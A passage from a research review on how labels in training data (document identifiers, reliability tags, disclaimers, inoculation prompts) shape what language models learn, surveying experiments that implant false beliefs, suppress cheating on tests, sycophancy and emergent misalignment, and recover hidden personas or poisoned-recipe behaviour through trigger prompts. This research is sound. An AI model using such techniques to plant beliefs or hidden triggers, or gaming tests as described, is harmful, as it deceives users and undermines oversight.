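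This explanation also fits the researchers' remedy, which was to replace some input tokens with random ones while still training the model to predict the original text. This made the preceding text a less reliable cue and improved recall at every position. For the 70B model, moving the first sentence then reduced recall by less than 2 percent. Doubling the length of standard training mostly improved recall of facts near the start.

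Position also affects word-for-word recall. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens. About 2 percent of the data came from public-domain books, including passages that filled the 8,192-token window and appeared between 1 and 128 times. They then prompted each model with 500 tokens of a passage and measured how much the next 500 tokens it generated overlapped with the original. Unrelated texts score about 0.18 on this measure.

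After 128 exposures, the 8B model scored 0.965 when the prompt came from the start of the passage. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt began even 64 or 128 tokens later, though longer prompts partly restored it. Xu and colleagues suggest that models use the earliest tokens as anchors for retrieval, and connect this to attention sinks. Hiding the start-of-document marker barely changed recall from the start, so the opening words themselves can serve as the anchor.

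In another version, the researchers replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each passage with unrelated book text and prompted the model with text from the part that remained. The 8B model then scored 0.181 after 128 exposures, no better than chance overlap. It had still learned to predict the text much better, as its perplexity (a measure of prediction error on which 1 is perfect) fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.6 after 128. The test did not isolate the effect of depth, because the prompts also lacked the unrelated text that had come first in training.

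Neither study used labels, but both reveal a problem for experiments that do. Moving a claim away from a label at the top also moves it deeper into the document, where the model might recall it less well even without a label. A fair test should either include an unlabelled control with the claim in the same place or vary the label's position and leave the claim where it is.

### Influence functions

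Heavy attention to a label during training does not mean that the label changes what the model learns. The update also depends on what the model reads from the label and on how much prediction error remains. Influence functions address learning more directly by estimating how a model's output would change if its training data included one more copy of an example z:

influence ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

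Here θ is the trained weights, L is the loss on the example, and f is the output of interest, such as the log probability of "1911" as an answer. The example pushes the weights in the direction −∇L, because training reduces the loss. The matrix H describes the curvature of the total training loss, and its inverse shrinks the push in directions where the rest of the data tightly constrains the weights. Multiplying by ∇f converts the resulting change in the weights into a change in the output.

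Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made this calculation practical for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The gradient for a document is a sum of one term per token, so they could also divide a document's influence among its tokens. They found that a single phrase or sentence sometimes accounts for most of the document's influence.

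A token-by-token map of influence can hide a label's effect, because the term for each token depends on the tokens before it, through the model's internal values, and on those after it, through the gradients. If the label "unverified forum post" changes what the model learns from "1911", the map may assign that influence to the words around "1911" and none to the label. Grosse and colleagues give a similar warning about punctuation marks that collect information from other tokens. They also derived two alternatives. One erases a token's loss, which tests its role as a target, and the other erases its input, which tests its role as context. Erasing the input would be the more relevant test for a label.

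The clearest result on placement in "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" is that training text has much more influence when the content of the prompt comes before the content of the completion. The paper measured how much invented training sentences would help a model complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with "Zorald Pfaff". Sentences with the office before the name had high influence, even when the wording varied. Sentences with the name first had much less, and deleting the office from them made no difference, so their remaining influence came from the name alone. Similarly, for a query that translated English into Mandarin, a training text with English first had an influence of 0.116, compared with 0.030 for the same text with Mandarin first. By analogy, training with a label after a claim would do little to help a model predict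 the claim from the label.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied variation within documents more closely in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. They then checked whether influence estimates could find those documents. In one setting, a simple gradient method that averaged over all tokens found 1 percent of them. Using only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30 percent.

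They also changed the loss used for the estimates. The gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct token, so a token the model predicts confidently gets almost no credit even if it states the fact. Removing this factor and keeping the top ten tokens raised recall to 100 percent. In one document that taught a sorting rule, the usual loss gave the most credit to irrelevant item names, while the new one favored words that stated the outcome.

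Influence may be less concentrated in other documents. On a separate benchmark, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model to see how many facts it lost. The new loss function identified more important documents, but restricting the score to ten tokens raised or lowered the accuracy drop by at most six points. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) presents another token-level method, which compares each training token's probability under updated versions of the model. In its examples, the method highlights descriptive phrases when the output is factual and first-person narration when the output imitates a style. A label about style might therefore concern tokens throughout a document, while a label about one false date concerns only a few.

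These estimates are especially limited for studying labels because they leave out any learning about when to attend to one. Grosse and colleagues calculated influence only through the layers that process each token separately and treated the attention weights as fixed. Influence functions also describe small changes around the final weights, so they can miss abrupt developments during training, such as the sudden drop in loss when a model first learns to attend to a relevant token. Directly measuring the effect of a label's distance requires training separate models on the same text with the label in different places.

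## Small experiments that move the label

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the same documents while varying where a label appeared in them. The label was an identifier unique to each document, and they wanted the model to cite the document behind an answer. If asked for the date of the Harrow Bridge, such a model would answer "1911" and name the forum post that gave the date. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can recall a document's label from a fact in that document.

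### One identifier in different places

The researchers generated 100,000 short documents about fictitious people. Each document mixed facts about two to four people and averaged about four sentences and 57 tokens. No fact appeared in more than one document. One document stated that "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams", along with facts about three other people. Its identifier, bro-goo-aus-joh, combined the first three letters of the four surnames.

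They trained TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on four versions of this collection. One had no identifiers, and the others had the identifier at the start of each document, at the end, or after every sentence. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the documents and cite a source. They tested the models on 20,000 questions about the other half. The models had trained on those documents and their identifiers, but not on any questions about them.

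When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice of citation was right for 47.3 percent of the questions it answered correctly. When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of the document, the model cited poorly. The end identifier worked only if the model, after answering, recited the rest of the document from memory before producing the identifier.

Placement also affected how accurately the models answered. The model with repeated identifiers answered 88.8 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 80.9 percent for the model without identifiers. The model with identifiers at the start did much worse than the others. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that it had come to depend on an identifier appearing before any fact, which resembles the dependence on web addresses that Gao and colleagues found. Repeating the identifiers increased the number of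 training tokens by about 80 percent and worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text the most.

Because the identifiers contained pieces of surnames, a model might have guessed them from the name in the question. To check, the researchers compared the model's ten most likely identifiers for pairs of questions about different people with the same surname. The lists overlapped by an average of only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random eight-digit identifiers also worked, though less well, with 39.8 percent of first citations correct.

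### Why a single identifier fails

Distance in tokens is an unlikely explanation, because a whole document was only about 57 tokens long. Khalifa and colleagues argue that a single identifier becomes tied to the whole document and not to each fact in it. For an identifier at the end of a four-fact document, training and testing involve different probabilities:

in training: p(identifier | fact₁, fact₂, fact₃, fact₄)

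in the test: p(identifier | one fact)

A model can learn to link an identifier to a whole document without being able to produce it when asked about a single fact from that document. It can produce the identifier if it first recites the document, because reciting rebuilds the context in which it learned the identifier. Its weights had therefore stored the link, but the question alone was not enough to retrieve it. Saito and colleagues found something similar for facts late in an article, which models had learned partly as continuations of the preceding text.

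Repeating the identifier puts one copy after the first sentence, where the model has only one fact to predict it from. But in the main experiments, citations improved only when the researchers also trained on three random orderings of each document's sentences. Copying the facts into other documents improved the answers but not the citations.

A likely reason, which the paper does not discuss, is that a model can copy every identifier after the first from earlier in the same document. The later identifiers then produce little prediction error, so the model learns little from them about the sentences before them. Shuffling puts a different fact before the first identifier each time.

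This would also help explain why the model cited documents with more facts less accurately. Over three random orderings, the chance that a given fact comes first at least once is 88 percent in a two-fact document, 58 percent in a four-fact document and 33 percent in an eight-fact document. Khalifa and colleagues instead attribute the decline to an identifier having to represent more knowledge when its document has more facts. Accuracy also declined with the method that recites the document first, which the copying argument doesn't cover.

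In early runs, the researchers also let tokens attend to other documents packed into the same training sequence. Citations became much worse because the model linked identifiers to facts from neighbouring documents. The researchers blocked this attention in all later experiments.

The improvement could come from closeness or from frequency, as with any repeated label, because each document contained about four copies of the identifier instead of one. Testing a version with four copies together at the end would have helped separate the two effects, but the experiment did not include one.

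### The same test on real documents

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, repeated the test on about 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B. They used titles as identifiers and compared several ways of attaching them. The table gives the percentage of citations that named the right document.

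| Training on the documents | Fictional documents | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| None, only fine-tuning on citation | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Title after each 768-token piece | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Title after each fact | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Title after whole documents and after sampled parts of them | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| Added questions and answers that use the title | 24.4% | 32.6% |

Moving the title from the end of a 768-token piece to the end of each fact made almost no difference. Huang and colleagues attribute the earlier success of repetition to rigid synthetic data. Every sentence in Khalifa and colleagues' documents stated a complete fact and included a person's full name, and the test questions followed fixed templates. A sentence in a real article may make sense only with the sentences before it, and a question about it may use different words. The synthetic result also required shuffling sentences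 freely, which real articles don't allow.

Other measurements support the idea that an identifier becomes tied to the whole document. A model trained with titles at the end of each piece named the right title 27.0 percent of the time when given the full text of a fictional document, and 5.8 percent of the time when given only part of it.

Huang and colleagues also trained for more passes over the same documents, which increased frequency without changing distance. This raised recall of the title from the full text to 74.6 percent. But recall of the title fell from 7.8 to 6.0 percent when the prompt gave only a single fact, in the form of a question and the model's own answer.

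The method that worked used a language model to write two kinds of new training examples. In the first, a question named a title and the answer gave facts from that document. In the second, the answer stated facts and cited the title after each. Putting the facts first helped more than putting the title first, and using both kinds gave the best results on both test sets in the table. Together they made the training data about seven times as large as the original documents, but quantity alone doesn't explain the gain. In a comparison on the fictional documents, repeating the original text didn't help, and paraphrasing the facts without teaching the model to use the titles was less effective.

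The wording of an identifier also mattered. In a preliminary test, a small Llama model trained on titles picked the right title for a scientific paper 53.3 percent of the time. When trained on numerical codes that placed similar papers in similar groups, it picked the right code only 2.0 percent of the time. A label in ordinary words, such as "unverified forum post", may therefore be easier to learn than a numerical code for the same source.

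### Tags that change what a model absorbs

Citation experiments test whether a model can recall a label, but a developer who marks a post as unverified usually wants the model to give the post less weight. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first version 2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to do this from its training data.

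The experiment used facts about 4,000 famous people, with their names replaced by random aliases. The training data had two kinds of text, definitions and questions, always in separate documents. Definitions linked an alias to a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag and "xyz" is the alias. Questions used only the alias, as in "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen". The tags were random strings, so they had no meaning before training.

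Training had two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions and questions together. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions. Definitions with the other tag never did. For example, one said that an alias meant Socrates, while the answers placed that person in the United Kingdom.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, half with each tag, and saw no questions about them. Only the tag indicated whether a definition was likely to be reliable.

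The researchers then asked Pythia-2.8B about the new aliases, and it answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training in the first stage changed how the model learned in the second. As in the theory of conditional training, the model learned different things from the two kinds of definition even though it predicted their text almost equally well during training.

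The difference grew as the tags became better indicators of reliability. When half of the definitions with each tag were correct in the first stage, the tag made no difference. When the tags were right 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable one.

One result does not fit a simple account of trust. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better if the definition had carried a tag it had never seen than if it had carried the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this. When they trained on both stages' data together, the model did better with the reliable tag.

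The effect also depended on model size, and among Pythia models it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. Larger models have learned more of the facts needed to tell whether a definition agrees with the answers, which may partly explain why size matters. But the effect does not require earlier training on language, since it also appeared, weakly, in a very small model trained from scratch on a number task, and in an image classifier.

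### Which side of the claim the label is on

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried all six orders of tag, alias and name. The table shows whether the tag changed what the model absorbed in the second stage.

| Order | Example | Effect of the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, alias, name | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | Yes |
| Alias, tag, name | xyz qwerty Cleopatra | Yes |
| Alias, name, tag | xyz Cleopatra qwerty | Weaker, and only on questions like those in training |
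| The three orders with the name before the alias | Cleopatra xyz qwerty | No clear effect |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the tag comes just before or just after the name. When it comes after, causal attention keeps it from affecting the prediction of the name. Moving the tag by one word removed most of its effect.

The last row reflects the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues give the example of a model that was trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" and did not produce Smith's name when prompted with "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". The loss explains much of this, because training on that sentence rewards predicting the office from the name but not the name from the office.

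Because of the reversal curse, the best position for a label depends on its purpose. A label before a claim can change what the model learns from the claim, while a label after it trains the recall that citation requires. Neither position does both, which may be why Huang and colleagues got their best results with training examples in both directions. Position relative to the claim also matters for web addresses on pretraining documents and for disclaimers on false statements, though those experiments use longer text.

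Krasheninnikov and colleagues used definitions only a few words long, so their results are about order and not distance. The results do not show whether a reliable tag would still work a thousand tokens away from the name.

### Two explanations for the tag effect

Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered two explanations, which could both be true. The first is gradient alignment. A gradient is the direction in which a change to the weights would most increase the loss, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_d be the gradient for a definition and g_q the gradient for a question about the same alias. After a small training step of size η on the definition, the loss on the question changes by about

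−η (g_d · g_q)

The dot product is large when the two gradients point in similar directions, in which case learning the definition also improves the answer to the question. If the gradients are unrelated, the model can memorize the definition without improving its answer.

The researchers measured these gradients for new definitions after first-stage training but before any training on those definitions. Gradients for definitions with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with the gradients for the matching questions, so the tag had changed the direction of the update that the definition would cause. A label can therefore affect what shared weights learn in a way that the toy model, with its single shared weight, could not represent.

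Why the gradients become aligned is less clear. Earlier theory suggests that training on small batches favors weights for which the gradients of different examples agree, and that this tendency weakens as batches grow. The tag effect did shrink with larger batches and almost disappeared when each step used nearly all the data. But the model's overall accuracy fell too, so the researchers did not treat the result as proof of this explanation.

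The second explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store the two kinds of definition slightly differently, then learn in the first stage to use only the reliable kind when it answers. To test this, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict which tag had accompanied the alias's definition, using the model's internal values as it processed a question.

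The models failed to recall the tag from the alias when the definitions had the order tag, alias, name, and succeeded with the order alias, tag, name. This fits the reversal curse, since only the second order trains the model to predict the tag from the alias. But the tag affected learning in both orders. In the first order, the tag changed how well the model learned the name during training, and the model probably did not look up the tag when it answered. A model could therefore give less weight to an unreliable source and still be unable to identify that source later.

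### Named sources and visible scores

A related experiment in *Taken out of context* used named sources. In the training data, two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of each of 60 fictitious chatbots. The outlet's name came before each description. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included an unsourced description that agreed with one of the outlets. The researchers then asked GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) what the remaining 20 chatbots did.

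The model gave TechNews's version 98 percent of the time when the descriptions without a source always agreed with TechNews, 92 percent when they agreed with it in three quarters of cases, and 60 percent when they agreed equally often with each outlet. This effect is much larger than the one from random tags, but the tasks differ. Here the model had to choose between two descriptions it had seen, and it only had to recall one, not use it to answer other questions.

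Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of invented people and also found that it favored sources that agreed with most of the other data. They then moved the source's name from the start of each biography to the end. The model's internal representations of the biographies fell into two groups, one for each set of sources, only when the name came at the start. Causal attention probably accounts for part of this. The comparison covered only representations, not which version of the facts the model came to prefer.

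Writing style can also indicate a source. When newspaper-style and novel-style biographies conflicted, the model preferred the newspaper-style version 63.9 percent of the time, even without labels. Style is present in every sentence, so it is never at a distance from the claim. But the preference disappeared when supporting biographies in a neutral style agreed equally often with both versions, and it reversed when nine out of ten agreed with the novel-style version.

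Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, show how strongly a model can rely on a label right next to the content. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always marked the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option at test time, the models chose that option 97 to 100 percent of the time. Replacing "Reward" with a nonsense word worked equally well. Without the note, the models still answered 72 to 78 percent of questions correctly on average, so a test without the label would have missed the dependence. The label in this experiment was in the prompt, whereas the random tags affected answers to prompts that did not contain them.

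Signs of reliability may matter less when training does not connect them to correct answers. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested this in synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Making the documents look more or less credible had little effect on how well the model learned the claim, possibly because the documents supported the same claim. In the experiments with named sources and writing styles, the training data included two conflicting versions, along with other data that showed which kind of source to prefer.

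## Experiments with warnings on false or unwanted content

A document's style or source only hints at whether it is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues also tested explicit warnings by training models on false documents that began with a notice that they were false.

### Documents headed with a disclaimer

Synthetic document finetuning starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model then writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. In their standard recipe, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, averaging about 500 tokens each, and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible news events to "egregious" falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

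Researchers tried three notices. One called the text "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data" to make models believe something false. A more conspicuous one read "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan". The longest summarized the false world and pointed out which parts were false.

The warnings weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The models could process the warnings, since they easily identified the documents as false when asked whether to trust them, but training on the same documents still implanted the claims.

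The results were similar when the researchers replaced the documents with chats and trained on both sides of the conversation. A notice at the start of the user's message worked slightly better than one at the start of the assistant's reply, but neither affected belief in plausible claims.

These tests could have missed a small effect. Without notices, belief in a claim usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and after that only egregious claims gained much on direct questions. With 40,000 documents, a notice might slow the learning of a plausible claim without changing the final score. Comparing models after a few thousand documents would show whether it does.

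The researchers also tried putting the information in separate documents. They first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about synthetic document finetuning and then on the false documents. Training on the paraphrases first did not reduce the model's belief in the claims.

### Asking the model to pretend

A different instruction worked much better in another chat experiment. The system prompt described the false world, labelled it false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When the researchers removed the prompt after training, the model did not believe any of the claims. The same kind of instruction at the top of documents prevented belief only in egregious claims, though it weakened belief in others on one test.

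Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model assigned what it learned to a role, which left its ordinary answers unchanged. Another possible explanation is that the instruction left the model little to learn. Even without training, a model prompted to pretend gave the false answer to most direct questions. Training on more such answers would then produce only small errors and small updates.

The longest disclaimer is harder to explain this way. It summarized the false claims, so it should also have made the documents easier to predict. Perhaps the model still had many details to learn, or the small errors added up over 40,000 documents.

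### A tag that states the claim

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a single model that would believe any claim in a special tag in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false claims in 31 subject areas and several hundred documents about each. Each document followed a tag that stated its claim, and the loss covered only the document. In one example, a 45-token tag states that Jupiter's Great Red Spot has disappeared, and a 187-token article on the subject follows.

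They then put new claims in the tag and questioned the model, a version of Qwen3-8B. An answer counted as belief only if it followed the claim and neither the answer nor the model's reasoning cited the tag or prompt as the source. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims, and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

There were 100 documents for each claim, so models that trained on more claims also trained on more text. A separate test kept the number of claims at 40 and varied the number of documents about each:

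| Documents per claim | No training | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a new claim in the tag | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Follows it without citing the prompt | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

At 500 documents per claim, the model had trained on about 20,000 documents and reached 0.32. In the main test, training on 10,000 documents about 100 claims produced 0.65. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of new claims, but it suggests that the variety of claims mattered more than the amount of text.

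All of these claims came from the same generator as the training claims. The rate was lower on false claims from two public datasets, but it also rose as the training claims became more varied, from about 0.16 after 100 training claims to about 0.6 after 4,000.

After training on the documents alone, the model endorsed false claims at a rate of 0.56 even when the prompt had no tag. The researchers therefore added ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant claim in the tag, and trained the model to answer them as it had before. They also included documents with true claims in the tag, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

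The learning rate affected this separation too. Three learning rates produced the same belief when the tag was present, but only the lowest left answers unchanged when the tag was absent. A test that always included the tag would not have shown this difference.

To look for signs of disbelief, Sutradhar and Roger decoded the model's internal values into words and counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "wrong". For false statements in the system prompt, the original model averaged 1.46 such words inside the tag and 1.74 outside it. The trained models averaged at most 0.01 inside and 0.31 to 0.34 outside. The tag therefore changed how the trained models processed the same statement.

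The beliefs were weaker than those from ordinary synthetic document finetuning. When a user objected twice, the model held to the claim in 47 percent of conversations. A 27-billion-parameter model followed about 90 percent of tagged claims after training on 1,000 or 4,000 of them, but the rate at which it did so without citing the prompt was 0.2 or less. It had mostly learned to follow the tag, which defeated the purpose here, though a developer might want that behavior from a source label.

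### Why variety can teach a model to use a label

If every document about the Harrow Bridge has the same warning, a model can memorize "1911" and predict it without using the warning. Memorization is less useful when thousands of documents make different claims. A model that learns to repeat what the warning states can predict all of these documents better, including those with claims it has never seen.

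The toy model from the theory section can illustrate this. Suppose there are N claims with equally many documents, and each claim has its own weight uⱼ, which acts with or without the tag. All of them share one label weight v, which represents the rule that a document repeats what its tag states. Each uⱼ grows only on documents about its own claim, while v grows on all of them, so v = aN·uⱼ. The label's share of the score is then

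a²N / (1 + a²N)

With attention a = 0.05, the label's share is 0.25 percent for one claim, 20 percent for 100 claims and 96 percent for 10,000. A real model can copy from its context before this training begins, which would increase the label's share.

This works only if one rule fits every claim. A general warning such as "The next statement is false" provides no such rule, because it doesn't indicate which false statement comes next. The longest disclaimer in *Believe It or Not* summarized the false claims, but they all belonged to one invented world, so the model could just memorize that world.

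Neither study combined the two approaches by putting one general warning on thousands of false claims and leaving matching true claims unmarked. A model might learn from that contrast to absorb less from text with the warning, as models did with random tags that marked reliability. Or it might learn only what sort of text follows the warning.

### Requests for unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, the label is an instruction that asks for an unwanted behaviour. A developer adds it to training examples that show the behaviour, and leaves it out when people use the model.

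Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers to math problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. The system prompt asked for Spanish in one training run, for capitals in another, and for neither in a third. They then tested the models with a neutral prompt that asked for concise answers:

| Request during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
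|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% |
| Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Capitals | 0% | 96% |

The model trained without a request learned both traits together. The two models trained with a request mostly showed only the trait that the request had not mentioned, although no training example showed that trait alone. The result fell from 75 percent to 35 percent when the test prompt did not ask for concise answers.

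A label can also get its meaning from earlier training. The researchers first trained a model to answer in German when the prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers under the Alice prompt, and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. A model that got the same German training without the first stage answered in German as Bob too.

In the insecure-code experiment described earlier, training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" prevented most emergent misalignment, the wider misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow fault. The model still wrote insecure code. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similar prompt without that detail did not.

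But the words in a prompt can matter more than its overall meaning. In one experiment, a model trained on lists of numbers generated by a model with a preference for owls named the owl as its favorite animal more often. The prompt "You hate owls" prevented this, but a prompt about loving birds did not.

In their paper of the same name, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested four other problems: code that cheats on tests, a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' mistakes, and toxic replies. Prompts that brought out more of a behaviour before training generally suppressed it better afterwards, with a correlation between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases.

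The fifth case fits the usual explanation less well. None of the requests made Qwen 2, a model without instruction training, cheat before training, yet they reduced cheating afterwards. The requests may have made cheating more likely before training, but not common enough to appear in the samples.

Small changes in wording could also weaken the effect. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with users' mistakes, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. In preliminary tests on two of the problems, longer training seemed to weaken inoculation too. Wichers and colleagues suggest that training may override the model's original understanding of the prompt.

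### Cues that bring the behaviour back

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) discusses Riché and Warncke's objection that if every training example has the same prompt, any trait in the data may come to depend on that prompt, whether or not the prompt describes it. Some of the apparent suppression would then come from testing with a different prompt. The controls in both *Inoculation Prompting* papers partly answer this objection, because unrelated instructions worked much less well than relevant ones. But the controls don't show that inoculation removes the behaviour.

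Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that unwanted behavior can return in full. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the format used for those 90 answers, the model replied "Hitler" 31 percent of the time. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this rate to at most 1 percent in seven of ten runs when the model was tested without a system prompt.

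Restoring the training prompt raised the rate of the persona to nearly 100 percent. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised it to 90 percent in some runs and left it at zero in others. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back. A second inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the 20th century, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts restored it.

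Misalignment also depended on which model wrote the training text. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When they tested it on other questions with the same prompt, it gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6 percent if another model had. Two other models were more misaligned after training on text that was harder for them to predict. These results support the idea that a label limits learning by making the text less surprising.

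A test prompt can restore the behaviour even if its wording doesn't resemble the training prompt's. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that similarity between the model's hidden states under the two prompts predicts whether the behaviour returns better than similarity in wording does.

Varying the wording of the request doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Dubiński and colleagues tested a dataset in which users asked in many ways for insecure code for teaching purposes. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing class materials. O'Brien and colleagues also varied the wording around their invented token, yet similar prompts without the token still brought back some misbehaviour.

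Different requests for the same behaviour don't give the model a contrast between examples with a request and examples without one. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds this contrast by repeating a small set of clean examples under many ordinary prompts and keeping the request on the remaining examples. Compared with standard inoculation, this substantially reduced the unwanted behaviour and preserved more of the wanted behaviour.

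But a model can also use the wrong feature to tell harmful examples from harmless ones, treating their topic as a label when nobody wrote one. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which contained poison. All the poisoned recipes were for fish dishes. When the model was then given a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. None were when the remark was about a road trip.

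### Differences between the experiments

| Method | What the label does | Claims or behaviours covered | Label in the test prompt | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Says the text is false | One false world per model | No | Plausible claims still believed |
| Instruction to pretend, in chats | Asks for false answers | One false world per model | No | Claims not believed |
| Tag with a claim | States the claim | 100 to 10,000 claims | Yes | New claims often believed |
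| Inoculation prompt | Requests a behaviour | Usually one behaviour | No | Behaviour reduced, but related prompts can restore it |

Sutradhar and Roger's high rates show that a model can learn to use a tag in its prompt, whereas the disclaimer tests measure what remains after the label is gone. Sutradhar and Roger's model also endorsed false claims when there was no tag, until they added examples to prevent it.

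The chat experiments in *Believe It or Not* give the closest comparison between a statement of falsity and a request. Only the instruction to pretend prevented belief in plausible claims. That instruction was also longer than the simple notices and was in the system prompt, so the request may not account for the whole difference. Inoculation prompts have a further advantage because they usually ask for something the model can already do, such as speaking Spanish, whereas a model can't produce the details of an invented world until it has read them.

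Loss masking probably explains less, because the label is in the model's context whether or not the model is trained to predict it. Masking can still affect the result. The standard recipe of Slocum and colleagues puts a short neutral marker before each document and masks the loss on the marker. Combined with ordinary web text, the masked marker made the model less likely to mention the claim in unrelated conversations, with little effect on belief. When they also trained on the marker, belief fell on some tests.

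None of these experiments varied distance while keeping the rest of the text the same. The documents were mostly a few hundred tokens long, so a training window could easily hold both the label and the content. Wichers and colleagues found in early tests that a request in the user's message harmed the model's abilities less than one in the system prompt. In their math task, the request came directly between the problem and the answer. But moving an instruction from the system prompt to the user's message also changes who appears to be giving it.

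## Pretraining with one label per document

In the experiments with disclaimers and tags, researchers trained finished models on documents about selected claims. In pretraining, developers label ordinary text on a much larger scale, usually with one label per document. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to CTRL, a 2019 language model. Its developers used web addresses, the names of Reddit forums and other structure in the training text as labels, which they called control codes. A user could steer what the model wrote by starting a prompt with a code.

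Gao and colleagues instead used web addresses as labels to speed up pretraining by up to 33 percent. Their method, metadata conditioning then cooldown (MeCo), trains a model first with the addresses and then without them. Putting suitable labels in the prompt improved the finished models further and reduced harmful output. But the researchers could not explain why training with labels also helps a model that no longer sees them.

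### What a label adds to a prediction

Castillo and colleagues explain the effect of a source label with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, a model has to estimate the source from the text so far:

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, source) · p(source | text)

The sum runs over the two sources. A label tells the model the source, so it needs only the first factor.

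A hypothetical example shows how the label's benefit can shrink with distance. Suppose a word has a probability of 20 percent in a Wikipedia article and 2 percent in a Reddit post. At the start of a Wikipedia article, a model with the label gives the word 20 percent, while a model without labels that treats both sources as equally likely gives it 11 percent. If each token of the article is typically 1.1 times as likely on Wikipedia as on Reddit, then after 50 tokens the model without labels assigns Wikipedia a probability of 99 percent and gives the word 19.8 percent. The label is still in the context, but it now raises the word's probability by only 0.2 percentage points.

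Information theory also limits the total benefit of a label. For an ideal model, the average reduction in loss from a label, summed over the document, can't exceed the label's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the label is before the model reads anything. For a label with three equally likely values, the limit is log 3, or about 1.1, whether the document has 200 tokens or 20,000. The limit is much higher for a web address, which has much higher entropy. Real models can exceed the limit because they are worse than an ideal model at inferring the label from the text.

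A label's effect on predictions can therefore fade with distance even when the model's attention to it does not. This does not apply to labels that cannot be inferred from the text, such as a warning that one date is false.

### Web addresses, quality scores and topics

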